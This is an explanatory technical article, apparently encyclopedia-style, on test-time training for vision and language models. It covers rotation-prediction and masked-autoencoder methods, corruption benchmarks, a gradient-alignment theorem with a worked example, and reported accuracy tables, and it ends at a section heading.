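# Test-time training for vision and language models: from object recognition to language modelling and video generation

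## What it means to train a model on its test input

Test-time training (TTT) is a family of machine-learning methods that update some of a model's weights using the input it is given, before or while it produces an answer. Most AI systems instead keep their weights fixed after training. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method under that name and tested it on single photographs. Researchers have since applied it to video, robots and long documents, where the changing weights also serve as a memory of earlier parts of the sequence.

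### Weights, loss and the line between training and use

A neural network applies a series of arithmetic operations to an input, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each kind of object it was trained to recognize. Changing the weights changes the probabilities for the same pixels. Large language models have billions of weights.

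A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on an example. A classifier's loss is low when it gave the correct class a high probability and high otherwise. Computing the loss normally requires the correct answer, called the *label*, which somebody has to supply.

A gradient step is the small correction that training repeats over and over. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly, and the list of these rates is the gradient. The step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

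W′ = W − η ∇ℓ(W)

Here W stands for the weights before the step and W′ for the weights after it. The loss is ℓ, its gradient is ∇ℓ, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets how far the weights move.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. It predicts each token from the tokens before it, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next.

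Practitioners separate training from use, which they call *test time* or *inference*. They also hold back a set of test examples, because a high score means little if the model has already seen the answers. Test-time training (TTT) doesn't break this rule, because it uses the test input and never its label. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) define TTT as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance. Fine-tuning a chatbot every hour on fresh news doesn't meet this definition, since at any given moment every user and every question gets the same model.

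### A training signal without a label

The first motive for TTT was *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a classifier trained only on photos taken in clear air might be given a foggy one. A person can still name the object, but fog lowers the contrast, softens the edges and produces pixel patterns that were absent from training. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports a fixed classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after simulated corruptions at the highest severity. The classifier named 68.3% of the images correctly when only the brightness had changed, and 38.6% under fog. Adding foggy photos to the training set helps with fog, but robustness to one corruption often fails to transfer to another, even a similar-looking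 one.

The foggy photo has no label, but it is a sample of the new conditions, and a loss can still be computed on it with an *auxiliary task*, one whose labels a program makes from the input itself. For example, the program can rotate the photo by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network predict the angle, or hide most of the photo and have the network fill in the missing pixels. This is called self-supervised learning. The *main task* is the one the user wants done, in this case naming the object. For text the two tasks can be the same, because every token in a document that a language model has already read is the correct answer to a next-token prediction.

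Practice at predicting angles can improve object recognition because the two tasks share weights. Sun and colleagues built a Y-shaped network, with a stem of shared layers that extract features from the image, one branch that names the object and another that predicts the angle. Before release, they trained the whole network on the sum of the two losses. At test time, a gradient step on the angle loss changes the stem, so the naming branch receives different features even though its own weights stay the same.

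### The loop, and what happens to the updates

Nearly every method in this line of work runs some version of the following loop.

1. An input arrives, without its label.
2. A program makes an auxiliary task from the input and computes the loss on it.
3. One or more gradient steps change some of the weights.
4. The model predicts on the main task with the changed weights.
5. The program either restores the trained weights or keeps the changed ones for the next input.

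After training on a test input, one can either restore the trained weights, called a *reset*, or keep the changed ones, called *carry-over* or online TTT. Gandelsman and colleagues reset after every image, so they don't need to assume that test images have anything in common. Carry-over assumes that successive inputs come from the same conditions or from slowly changing ones. Where that holds, both evidence and mistakes build up from one input to the next.

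A model can also keep its updates for longer than a single prediction before it is reset. A language model that trains as it reads, for example, may keep them until the end of a document and start afresh on the next. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, treat the lifetime of an update and the amount of data behind it as separate choices, because a method can learn from one video frame and keep the result for the whole stream. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, point out that the software must verify each reset, or traces of one input can leak into the handling of another.

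The weight updates on one test input or sequence make up the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* is the training that takes place before release. In the 2020 method the outer loop only prepared the two tasks side by side, by looking for weights W that make this sum small:

ℓ_main(W) + ℓ_aux(W)

This asks for weights that work well as they stand, although the model will never use them as they stand. Later methods put the inner loop inside the outer one and minimise the main loss *after* the update:

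ℓ_main(W′), where W′ = W − η ∇ℓ_aux(W)

For each training example, the outer loop performs the inner update, measures the main loss with the resulting weights W′, and adjusts the starting weights W so that later inner updates lead to a lower main loss. Because W′ is computed using a gradient, adjusting W requires gradients of gradients, which are slower to compute but supported by standard software. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) also use the outer loop to learn the auxiliary task, instead of choosing it by hand.

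### Only one future happens

The case for training on the test input rests on the limited capacity of a fixed model, which has to be ready for fog, snow, sensor noise, night and every other condition it might meet. Gandelsman and colleagues argue that this readiness limits how good the model can be under any particular condition, and that because only one of the possible futures will occur, it would be better to wait for that future and adapt to it.

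The idea is much older than deep learning. In 1982, Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised, "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step" (quoted in *Transductive Active Learning*, 2024). Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik call inference that follows this advice *transduction* in *Learning by Transduction* (2013, first published in 1998). Induction derives a general rule from examples and applies it to new cases, while transduction goes directly from particular cases to other particular cases without needing an explicit rule. Their algorithm takes the labelled points and one new point, tries each possible label on the new point, and compares the two outcomes.

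Transduction did not always beat standard methods, even in its proponents' own experiments. In a test on 100 handwritten 2s and 7s, the algorithm of Gammerman and colleagues made five errors and left one digit undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) made one error. They attributed this to optimising the confidence of each prediction at the expense of its accuracy. TTT shares the principle of transduction but uses very little of its method, as Sun and colleagues acknowledged. In practice it is closer to *local learning*, which fits a small model to the training examples nearest each test input.

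Sun's doctoral thesis, *Test-Time Training* (2023), gives two arguments for training on the test input, and they make different predictions. On the sampling view, the test input is a rough sample from an unknown distribution, so TTT should help only under distribution shift, and should help more as more inputs arrive. On the capacity view, each input gets its own model, so the weights don't have to fit all the other inputs. TTT should then help even without shift, and should work best on one input at a time. Most of the results in the thesis favoured the sampling view, though Sun believed in the capacity view.

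Some later evidence supports his argument. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) took fixed image features and trained one classifier on all of ImageNet. Then, for each test image, they trained a new classifier on the 50 most similar training images. Accuracy rose from 71.26% to 72.56%, with no distribution shift and no additional training data. The gain is small, and in their experiments it shrank as models grew, which fits the argument because a larger model has less need to save capacity. Their method also uses labels from the training set, so it does not show that self-supervision on a single input would work as well.

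### Could one example simply damage the model?

Ordinary training averages over very many examples, so the quirks of any one have little effect. A few training steps on one foggy picture might fit the model to that picture's quirks and spoil what it already did well. Sun and colleagues wrote that their set-up "abuses a single image", and were surprised that their gains were so consistent.

A little algebra shows what the outcome depends on. For a small step, the main loss after the update is approximately

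ℓ_main(W′) ≈ ℓ_main(W) − η ∇ℓ_main(W) · ∇ℓ_aux(W)

The last term is the inner product of the two gradients. The step on the auxiliary task lowers the main loss when this product is positive and raises it when it is negative. Nobody can check the sign on a live input, because computing ∇ℓ_main requires the missing label. The method therefore depends on choosing an auxiliary task whose gradient tends to align with the main task's. Rotation prediction can fail to meet this condition. An aeroplane in an empty sky looks plausible at almost any angle, and Sun and colleagues saw no improvement on aeroplanes.

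The result also depends on the number of update steps. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which the input includes a few solved examples and the updates are small enough to treat the model as linear in them. After T steps, the model has removed a fraction 1 − (1 − ρλ)^T of its error on those examples along each direction in which its predictions can move, where λ measures how strongly the updates act along that direction and ρ is a rescaled learning rate. At first only the directions with large λ change much, but as T grows every fraction approaches one, and the model fits the noise in the examples along with the pattern. The best stopping point depends on how noisy the examples are, so no fixed number of steps suits every input. Real networks are not linear, and Wakayama offers the analysis as a guide to design, not a full theory,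 but it matches the common experience that extra steps can make results worse.

A model that fits its test input better after training on it has not necessarily improved on anything else. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) copied the state of a small language model just before a chunk of text that the model had generated itself. Both copies processed the chunk, but only one kept the update. Its loss was 0.137 nats lower than the other's on the chunk, but 0.038 nats higher on the next passage of human-written text. When the stream consisted of human-written text, however, keeping the updates lowered the average loss by 0.034 nats.

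### Other ways to improve a model in use

*In-context learning* is the usual way to get new behaviour from a language model without training. The user puts examples or documents in the prompt, and the model uses them through attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model's weights do not change. The software stores a growing cache of earlier tokens, but Niu and colleagues do not count this as learning, since filling the cache is part of running the model normally. The cache also explains some of the interest in TTT. With full attention, the computation for each new token grows with the length of the text, whereas a fixed set of weights stays the same size however much text the model processes.

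*Retrieval* keeps information outside the model, in a store that a program searches when a question comes in. *Select-TTT* (2026) distinguishes it from test-time training on the grounds that its memory sits outside the parameters. The game-playing agent in *Sensi* (2026) is a borderline case. It writes what it learns to a database and inserts that knowledge into its prompt on every turn, so its behaviour changes over hundreds of turns while its weights stay fixed. The terminology is unsettled, and Niu and colleagues would call this test-time *learning*, a wider term that includes writing to an external memory, but it is not test-time training in the sense used here.

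A model can also use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer or by producing several answers and picking one. Afdideh and colleagues class this as executing a model, because the weights don't change. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) combines it with TTT by training a model on its own reasoning attempts at a problem. The updated model then writes the final solution.

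The method most similar to test-time training is *test-time adaptation*, which also updates weights but starts from a finished model that was not prepared for such updates. For instance, it may push the model's predictions on unlabelled inputs towards greater confidence. Many language-model papers use the two names loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers in this area and places the area between running a frozen model and retraining one offline.

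### The lineage from 2020 to 2026

Parts of the idea are older than the name. They include *fast weights*, which change quickly in response to recent data, and *dynamic evaluation*, in which a language model keeps training on the text it is predicting. The works below form the main line of research since 2020. The minute-long video work is *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, by Dalal, Koceja and colleagues, which Hong lists among the foundations of the field in *Three Levels of TTT*.

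| Year | Work | What the model trains on in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues | One test photo, by predicting its rotation |
| 2022 | Gandelsman and colleagues | One test photo, by reconstructing hidden patches |
| 2023 | Sun, thesis chapter on video streams | Current and past frames of a video |
| 2024 | Sun and colleagues | A sequence of tokens, inside layers whose memory is a small model |
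| 2025 | Dalal, Koceja and colleagues | A minute-long video, while generating it |
| 2025 | Tandon and colleagues | A long text, by next-token prediction from end to end |
| 2026 | *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | A single open problem, by reinforcement learning |
| 2026 | *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* | Its own reasoning attempts at a problem |

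## Adapting to one image by predicting its rotation

Sun and colleagues needed an auxiliary task that a program could generate from a single photo and that a network could solve only by recognising what the photo showed. They chose rotation prediction. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) had introduced it for a different purpose, to train networks on large sets of unlabelled photos so that a classifier would later need fewer labels.

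### Why the angle is a useful label

People usually photograph things the right way up, so each kind of object has a typical orientation in photos. Gidaris and colleagues argued that to predict an image's rotation, a network has to find the main object, recognise it and know which way up such objects normally appear. They mapped where their trained network's features were strongest and found eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the regions that a network trained on object labels also relied on.

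Quarter turns also leave no artefacts, because a program can make them by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels. Resizing an image leaves faint artefacts, and a network could learn to detect those and ignore the object. The task fails on photos that contain only round objects, because all four angles look equally plausible.

Gidaris and colleagues tested the features learned by predicting rotation on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photos in ten classes. They trained the first two blocks of a network on rotation alone, froze them, and trained only the last block on object labels. The network classified 91.16% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.80% when they trained all of it on labels and 72.50% when the frozen blocks held random weights. In a four-block version, a classifier built on the second block's features scored 89.06%, and one built on the fourth block's scored 61.73%.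 They guessed that the later layers specialise in judging angles.

### The network and its ten steps

That pattern suggests letting the two tasks share the early layers and separating them before the end, as in the Y-shaped network of Sun and colleagues. They used ResNets, standard image classifiers whose layers are stacked in groups, with 26 layers for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network splits after the second of its three groups, and the ImageNet network after the third of its four. The rotation branch has the same layers as the object branch, except that its last layer has four outputs.

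When a test image arrives, the program makes a batch of copies with random crops and mirror flips, as in training. It rotates the copies, computes the loss for predicting the angles, and takes a gradient step on the shared layers. It does this ten times, with a fresh batch from the same image each time. The learning rate is 0.001, the same as at the end of ordinary training. The network then classifies the image with the updated shared layers and the original object branch, and the program discards the update. Updating the rotation branch as well made a negligible difference.

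Sun and colleagues calculate that the method is slower than plain classification by a factor of twice the batch size times the number of steps, so ten steps with a batch of 32 copies would make it 640 times slower. They suggested two ways to speed it up but did not test either thoroughly. The first was to take fewer, larger steps. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 did almost as well as ten steps at 0.001, as expected, since the weights move about the same total distance. The second was to update only when the rotation loss on the image exceeds a threshold. About 80% of test images fell below it, and the remaining 20% contained most of the images that the classifier got wrong.

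### Why the network needed group normalisation

Most ResNets of the time used *batch normalisation*, which rescales each feature by its mean and variance across the images in a batch. In ordinary training, a batch contains many different photos, so these statistics describe photos in general. In test-time training, every item in the batch is a copy of the same photo, so the statistics are poor estimates. Sun and colleagues switched to *group normalisation*, which computes the statistics within each image, over groups of features, so they don't depend on the batch's size or content.

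They also reported results with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial damage. To make test-time training work at all, they updated only on images with a high rotation loss. It reduced the average error over 15 kinds of damage from 46.5% to 35.9%. The online version failed because the bad statistics did more harm over thousands of steps. But the plain classifier with group normalisation already had an average error of 34.6% without test-time training, so for this network changing the normalisation improved robustness more than taking ten steps on each image.

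### The corruption benchmarks

The damaged images came from a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It uses programs to apply 15 corruptions in four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation), each at five levels of severity. Applying them to the ImageNet validation photos produces ImageNet-C, and applying them to the CIFAR-10 test set produces CIFAR-10-C. Researchers are supposed to train on clean images only, and the variety of corruptions makes it hard to score well by preparing for a particular one.

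Hendrycks and Dietterich had reason to want such a test because error on clean photos had fallen a great deal from AlexNet in 2012 to ResNets, but the extra error that corruption caused had hardly changed.

Sun and colleagues compared TTT with two models that stayed fixed at test time. One was a plain classifier. The other was trained jointly to recognise objects and predict rotations, an approach that Hendrycks and others proposed in 2019. The second comparison is more important because it separates the benefit of training on rotations in advance from the benefit of updating on the test image. Sun and colleagues also made this baseline strong. Their jointly trained model averaged 22.8% error over all corruptions and severities, against 28.6% for the original version, which used a network four times as large.

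The table gives their results, with their corruption figures at the highest severity averaged over the 15 types.

| Test set | Measure | Plain | Joint training | TTT, one image | TTT, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (clean) | Error, % | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | Error, % | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Error, % | 17.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 | – |
| ImageNet (clean) | Accuracy, % | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
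| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Accuracy, % | 13.4 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 33.7 |
| VID-Robust | Accuracy, % | 62.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

On both corruption benchmarks, joint training alone accounts for roughly a third of single-image TTT's gain over the plain classifier. The test-time updates removed 2.3 percentage points of error on CIFAR-10-C but only about 0.6 at the mildest severity, so the method helped more where the shift was larger. TTT with a reset improved on joint training for all 15 corruptions on both benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. Under simulated frosted glass on ImageNet-C, for example, accuracy rose from 6.7% to 6.8%.

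Sun and colleagues also tried adversarial logit pairing, which trains a classifier to resist images altered to fool it. Its average error at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C was 30.0%, slightly lower than single-image TTT's. But its error was 73.6% on images with severely altered contrast and 16.5% on clean images, about twice TTT's. TTT did not lose accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where its error was 0.2 points lower than joint training's, a difference that held over repeated trials.

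### Keeping the update for the next image

The online version keeps its updates from one image to the next and takes one step per image. Its gains are far larger. On ImageNet-C under severe Gaussian noise, the plain classifier classified 1.3% of images correctly, single-image TTT 3.1%, and online TTT 26.3%. Online accuracy had risen a great deal after 10,000 images and was still rising at the end of all 50,000. Some corruptions were exceptions, including frosted glass, where accuracy stayed at 6.6%.

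These results fit the sampling view in Sun's thesis, since the gains grew as more images arrived. They also depend on the set-up, in which each stream contained one corruption at one severity. Sun and colleagues shuffled the test set, so the classes arrived well mixed, whereas a camera produces long runs of similar frames, during which the weights can drift.

In a second experiment on CIFAR-10-C, the noise increased steadily from severity 1 to severity 5 over the stream. Every method's error rose, but online TTT's rose more slowly than joint training's.

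The most surprising comparison was with unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled images from the old conditions and unlabelled images from the new ones. An earlier method by Sun and others did this with rotation prediction, and for the comparison it trained on the entire unlabelled test set in advance. Online TTT had only the images that had already gone by, but it still had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The exceptions were impulse noise (30.6% against 20.8%) and contrast. Sun and colleagues suggested that domain adaptation has to find features that work for both the old and the new images, whereas online TTT can forget the old ones. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

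### Shifts that nobody simulated

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce but may not resemble the differences that occur in practice, such as the one between the original CIFAR-10 test set and CIFAR-10.1. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) introduced CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new images that matches the make-up of the original test set as closely as its creators could manage. Standard classifiers dropped from 93% accuracy on the original set to about 85% on the new one. People do equally well on both, and nobody had identified what differed.

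On CIFAR-10.1, Sun and colleagues' plain classifier had 17.4% error. Joint training reduced this to 16.7%, and TTT reduced it further to 15.9%. They reported this as the first improvement of an existing model on CIFAR-10.1, but acknowledged that it was small compared with the drop in accuracy from the original CIFAR-10 test set. Joint training accounted for nearly half of the improvement. TTT added the other 0.8 points, equivalent to 16 of the 2,000 images.

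VID-Robust tests whether a classifier trained on still photos can handle video frames. It has 1,109 short clips in 30 classes. Accuracy was 62.7% for the plain model, 63.5% with joint training, 63.8% with single-image TTT and 64.3% with online TTT. Most of the single-image gain came from joint training, and the test-time updates added the other 0.3 points, or about three frames. The evidence for single-image updates is weaker on both of these natural shifts than on simulated corruption.

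### When a step on one task helps the other

The first-order approximation in the previous section implies that a small auxiliary step helps when the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. Sun and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Write g_main and g_aux for the two gradients on the test image at the trained weights W. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The main loss is convex in the weights, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl.
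- The main loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move.
- Neither gradient is ever longer than G.
- On this image, g_main · g_aux > ε, for some positive ε.

Then one gradient step on the auxiliary loss, with learning rate η = ε/(βG²), strictly lowers the main loss. The reason is visible in the bound that smoothness gives:

ℓ_main(W − η g_aux) ≤ ℓ_main(W) − η (g_main · g_aux) + ½ η²β ‖g_aux‖²

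The middle term lowers the loss by at least ηε because the gradients agree, and the last term, which comes from curvature, raises it by at most ½η²βG². With the stated learning rate, the decrease is at least ε²/(βG²) and the increase is at most half of that, so the loss falls by at least ε²/(2βG²). This calculation requires smoothness but not convexity, which Sun and colleagues also use in their proof.

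A model small enough to work through by hand shows both outcomes. The input is x = 1. The model has two shared weights, A = (1, 1), a main branch with weights v = (1, 0.5) and an auxiliary branch with weights w = (0.5, 1). Each branch multiplies its weights by the shared weights and adds the products, so the main prediction is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the auxiliary prediction is also 1.5. The loss for each task is half the squared error.

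Suppose the auxiliary label, which the program has, is 2.5. The auxiliary prediction is too low by 1, and the gradient of its loss with respect to A is (−0.5, −1). A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the shared weights to (1.05, 1.1). The main branch hasn't changed, but its prediction is now 1.05 + 0.55 = 1.6.

If the true main label is 2, the step reduces the main loss from ½(0.5)² = 0.125 to ½(0.4)² = 0.08. The gradient of the main loss before the step was (−0.5, −0.25), and its inner product with the auxiliary gradient is +0.5. If the true label is 1, the main prediction was already too high, the inner product is −0.5, and the same step raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.18. The input, the auxiliary label and the update are the same in both cases, which differ only in the missing main label.

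In this model the inner product is positive when both predictions are wrong in the same direction and v · w is positive. The second condition means that the branches use the shared weights in broadly similar ways. Even when both conditions hold, too large a step can increase the main loss. After one step with learning rate η the main prediction is 1.5 + η, so a learning rate of 0.5 gives the target of 2 exactly, and any rate above 1 leaves the loss higher than before. Taking too many steps can also make the prediction worse. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction reaches 1.99 after seven steps, then passes 2 and approaches 2.3, because training continues until the *auxiliary* error is gone.

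### What the theorem leaves open

Deep networks are not convex, the method takes ten steps where the theorem allows one, and a lower loss on an image may not change the predicted class, so Sun and colleagues tested the idea by experiment. For each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, they used the labels to compute the average inner product of the two gradients on the shared layers and compared it with the improvement in test error. The correlation was 0.93 for the single-image version and 0.89 for the online version.

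This is good evidence that gradient agreement predicts which test sets will benefit, but weaker evidence about individual images, because each of the 75 points is an average over a whole test set. Corruption severity may also explain some of the correlation, since badly corrupted images tend to produce larger gradients and more errors to fix.

The larger gap is practical, because computing g_main requires the label, which is unavailable at test time. The rotation loss can be computed without the label and, as the 80/20 split showed, indicates which images the classifier is likely to get wrong. But it does not show whether an update would move the prediction in the right direction.

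*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still assumes a version of this condition in its theory, and also measures it using labels. Its experiments used Tent, which updates a classifier towards more confident predictions and has no rotation task. On shuffled ImageNet-C, the agreement was positive and Tent raised accuracy by 14.66 points. When neighbouring images in the stream were made strongly correlated, the agreement turned negative and accuracy fell by 12.65 points, with no improvement on any of the 15 corruptions. The sign of the agreement mattered more than its size. Agreement was much weaker on CIFAR-10-C than on CIFAR-100-C, its hundred-class counterpart, but accuracy rose by 22.96 points on CIFAR-10-C and only 14.13 on CIFAR-100-C.

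### Aeroplanes, and the choice of task

Sun and colleagues took seven classes from VID-Robust, shrank the frames to CIFAR-10 size and ran their CIFAR-10 model on them. Average accuracy rose from 42.4% with joint training to 45.2% with TTT. Dogs improved from 15.5% to 21.6%, and ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, although the ship percentages match six and seven correct out of nine, so that gain may come from very few frames. TTT failed to improve accuracy on aeroplanes, which stayed at 70.2%.

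Sun and colleagues found a second problem in the aeroplane frames besides the empty skies. Most frames had black margins along two sides, so a network could predict the angle from the margins alone. The margins make the task trivial and an empty sky makes it unanswerable, so the loss carries no information about the object in either case. They concluded that the auxiliary task must be both well defined and non-trivial. This explanation is plausible, but it came from inspecting examples afterwards and doesn't cover cars, which stayed at 42.6% under every method.

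A related failure can occur even when the two tasks agree closely in training. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) used a toy problem in which a small network solved both tasks almost perfectly, and then shifted and rotated the data. TTT worked well under mild shifts, but under a large one, training on the auxiliary task pushed the boundary between the main classes further from its correct position.

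They also derived what happens in the extreme case where updates continue until the features contain nothing about the main task beyond the auxiliary label. Accuracy then depends only on how well the auxiliary label predicts the main one. Rotation angles are chosen at random, so they carry no information about the class, and with ten equally common classes the formula gives 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. Ten small steps from a trained model stay far from that limit, but the result shows why training until the rotation loss is zero would be a bad rule.

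Liu and colleagues then re-tested the rotation method on CIFAR-10-C with a larger network and batches of 256 test images. Average error was 29.1% without adaptation and 14.3% with rotation TTT. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on the test images, without an auxiliary task, gave 15.7%. Much of the gain therefore doesn't need a gradient step when many test images are available at once. Replacing rotation with a contrastive task, in which the network learns to match two altered copies of the same image, gave 10.7%.

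An auxiliary task that helps more during training can help less at test time. In *MT3* (2021), joint training with a different matching task gave 7.3 points higher average accuracy on corrupted images than joint training with rotation. But updating that model on a test image lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points on average, whereas updating the rotation model raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The auxiliary task also needs to be included in training, at least for reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. In that setting, *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) reports that TTT brought little or no improvement to a model trained only on the main task.

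Conflict between the tasks was still a research problem years later. Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025), in *CTA*, trained separate networks for the two tasks and then aligned their features, to keep the auxiliary updates from interfering with the main task. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, they reported 87.42% accuracy, compared with 65.99% for an unadapted network and about 80% to 83% for four earlier test-time training methods. Such figures are hard to compare across papers because experimental setups differ. The full method of Liu and colleagues reached 90.2% accuracy in their own experiments but about 81.5% in those of Barbeau and colleagues, who started from a weaker baseline and used smaller batches.

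Liu and colleagues adapted their models to batches of test images, as did Barbeau and colleagues. Gandelsman and colleagues still adapted to one image at a time and reset the model after each, but they trained it to reconstruct hidden patches instead of predicting rotation.

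## Adapting to one image by reconstructing hidden patches

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced rotation prediction because the angle is often too easy or too hard to predict, as the aeroplane frames had shown. Their replacement, reconstructing hidden patches, relies on the fact that nearby regions of a natural image are related, so the visible parts carry information about the missing ones.

### Masked autoencoding

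The task comes from the *masked autoencoder*, a network that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021 for learning from unlabelled photos. The method divides an image into a grid of patches, typically 196, and hides a random 75% of them. An encoder processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller decoder takes the encoder's output, with a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels in the hidden patches. The encoder and decoder are both vision transformers, which process patches much as a language model processes tokens.

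Gandelsman and colleagues used the same Y-shaped design as the rotation method. The encoder f is the shared stem, the decoder g is the auxiliary branch, and a recognition head h names the object. They froze a large encoder that had been pre-trained on ImageNet photos without labels, then trained only the head on labelled photos. The head is itself a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They call this training method *ViT probing*.

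### Why fine-tuning spoils the method

Fine-tuning, the more common method, trains the encoder and the head together on the labels. It produced a better fixed classifier than probing on 10 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, but it worked poorly with test-time training. Fine-tuning specialises the encoder for recognition, and the head comes to depend on features that exist only for that task. Test-time steps on the reconstruction loss then specialise the encoder for reconstruction, and those features disappear. With probing, the head learns to use the features of an encoder trained for reconstruction, so a little more reconstruction training disturbs it less.

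The 2020 method avoided this problem by training on both tasks at once. Gandelsman and colleagues tried that too, but could not get joint training to match probing on ordinary ImageNet photos.

### Twenty steps on one image

When a test image x arrives, the program makes a batch of 128 copies, each with a different random 75% of its patches hidden. It then takes a gradient step on the encoder and decoder to reduce

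ℓ_aux(g(f(mask(x))), x)

and repeats this 20 times with fresh masks. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.005 and momentum, which means that each step also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The updated encoder f_x then processes the whole image with nothing hidden, and the prediction is h(f_x(x)). Finally, the program restores the trained weights. Freezing the decoder during the 20 steps made almost no difference.

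To classify one photo, the procedure trains on 2,560 masked copies of it, although the encoder processes only a quarter of each copy. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged that this is slower than using a fixed model and did not try to make it fast.

The share of patches hidden at test time also affected accuracy. With ten steps per image, accuracy across the 15 corruptions at the highest severity averaged 38.6% with half the patches hidden, 39.6% with 75% and 34.8% with 90%. These results don't show that 75% is the best setting in general, since the encoder's pre-training always hid 75%. Hiding half was also better for some corruptions, including Gaussian noise (27.1% against 25.1%).

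### Choosing an optimiser without a validation set

The rotation method reused the final learning rate from ordinary training. In masked-autoencoder training the learning rate falls to zero by the end, so Gandelsman and colleagues instead compared two optimisers, each at its best learning rate.

AdamW, the optimiser used in pre-training, improved accuracy at first and then reduced it as the steps continued. Choosing when to stop would require labelled images from the new conditions, which aren't available when adapting to a single unlabelled photo. The reconstruction loss can't show when to stop either, because it can keep falling while recognition gets worse. With SGD, accuracy was still improving after 20 steps on every distribution shift tested, so the computing budget could determine the number of steps.

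They did not explain the difference, but one plausible cause is how the optimisers set step size. SGD moves a weight in proportion to its gradient, so the steps shrink as the loss levels off. AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradient, so weights with tiny gradients can still move a long way.

SGD still needs some tuning, because choosing the learning rate also requires labelled images. But Gandelsman and colleagues kept the same settings for all their other datasets, so the gains are less likely to have come from tuning to one benchmark.

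### Results on corrupted images

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for three fixed models and for test-time training applied to the probed model. The last row averages all 15 corruptions.

| Corruption | Joint training, % | Fine-tuning, % | Probing, % | Probing with TTT, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.8 | 22.0 | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| Glass blur | 16.3 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 36.9 |
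| Defocus blur | 26.7 | 33.9 | 24.2 | 34.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 39.9 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 25.7 | 36.4 | 38.6 | 44.7 |
| Contrast | 4.5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Brightness | 62.3 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 |

Test-time training had the highest accuracy on every corruption. On average, it gained 11.2 points over probing and 8.8 points over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the fairer baseline because someone who wanted a fixed classifier would probably fine-tune. On defocus blur, fine-tuning alone achieved almost all of test-time training's gain over probing.

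The fixed models could also have been stronger. Fine-tuning normally includes random changes to the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of the training photos. Gandelsman and colleagues left these out because they resemble the benchmark's corruptions. That is reasonable for a study of unforeseen conditions, but engineers would use the changes.

As with rotation, the method helped more when the damage was worse. After ten steps, the average gain over probing was about 2 points at severity 1 and 7.5 points at severity 5. Ten steps slightly reduced accuracy in a few cases. Under severe brightness changes, for example, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 67.7%, though twenty steps raised it to 69.1%.

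### Classes without an upright position, and natural shifts

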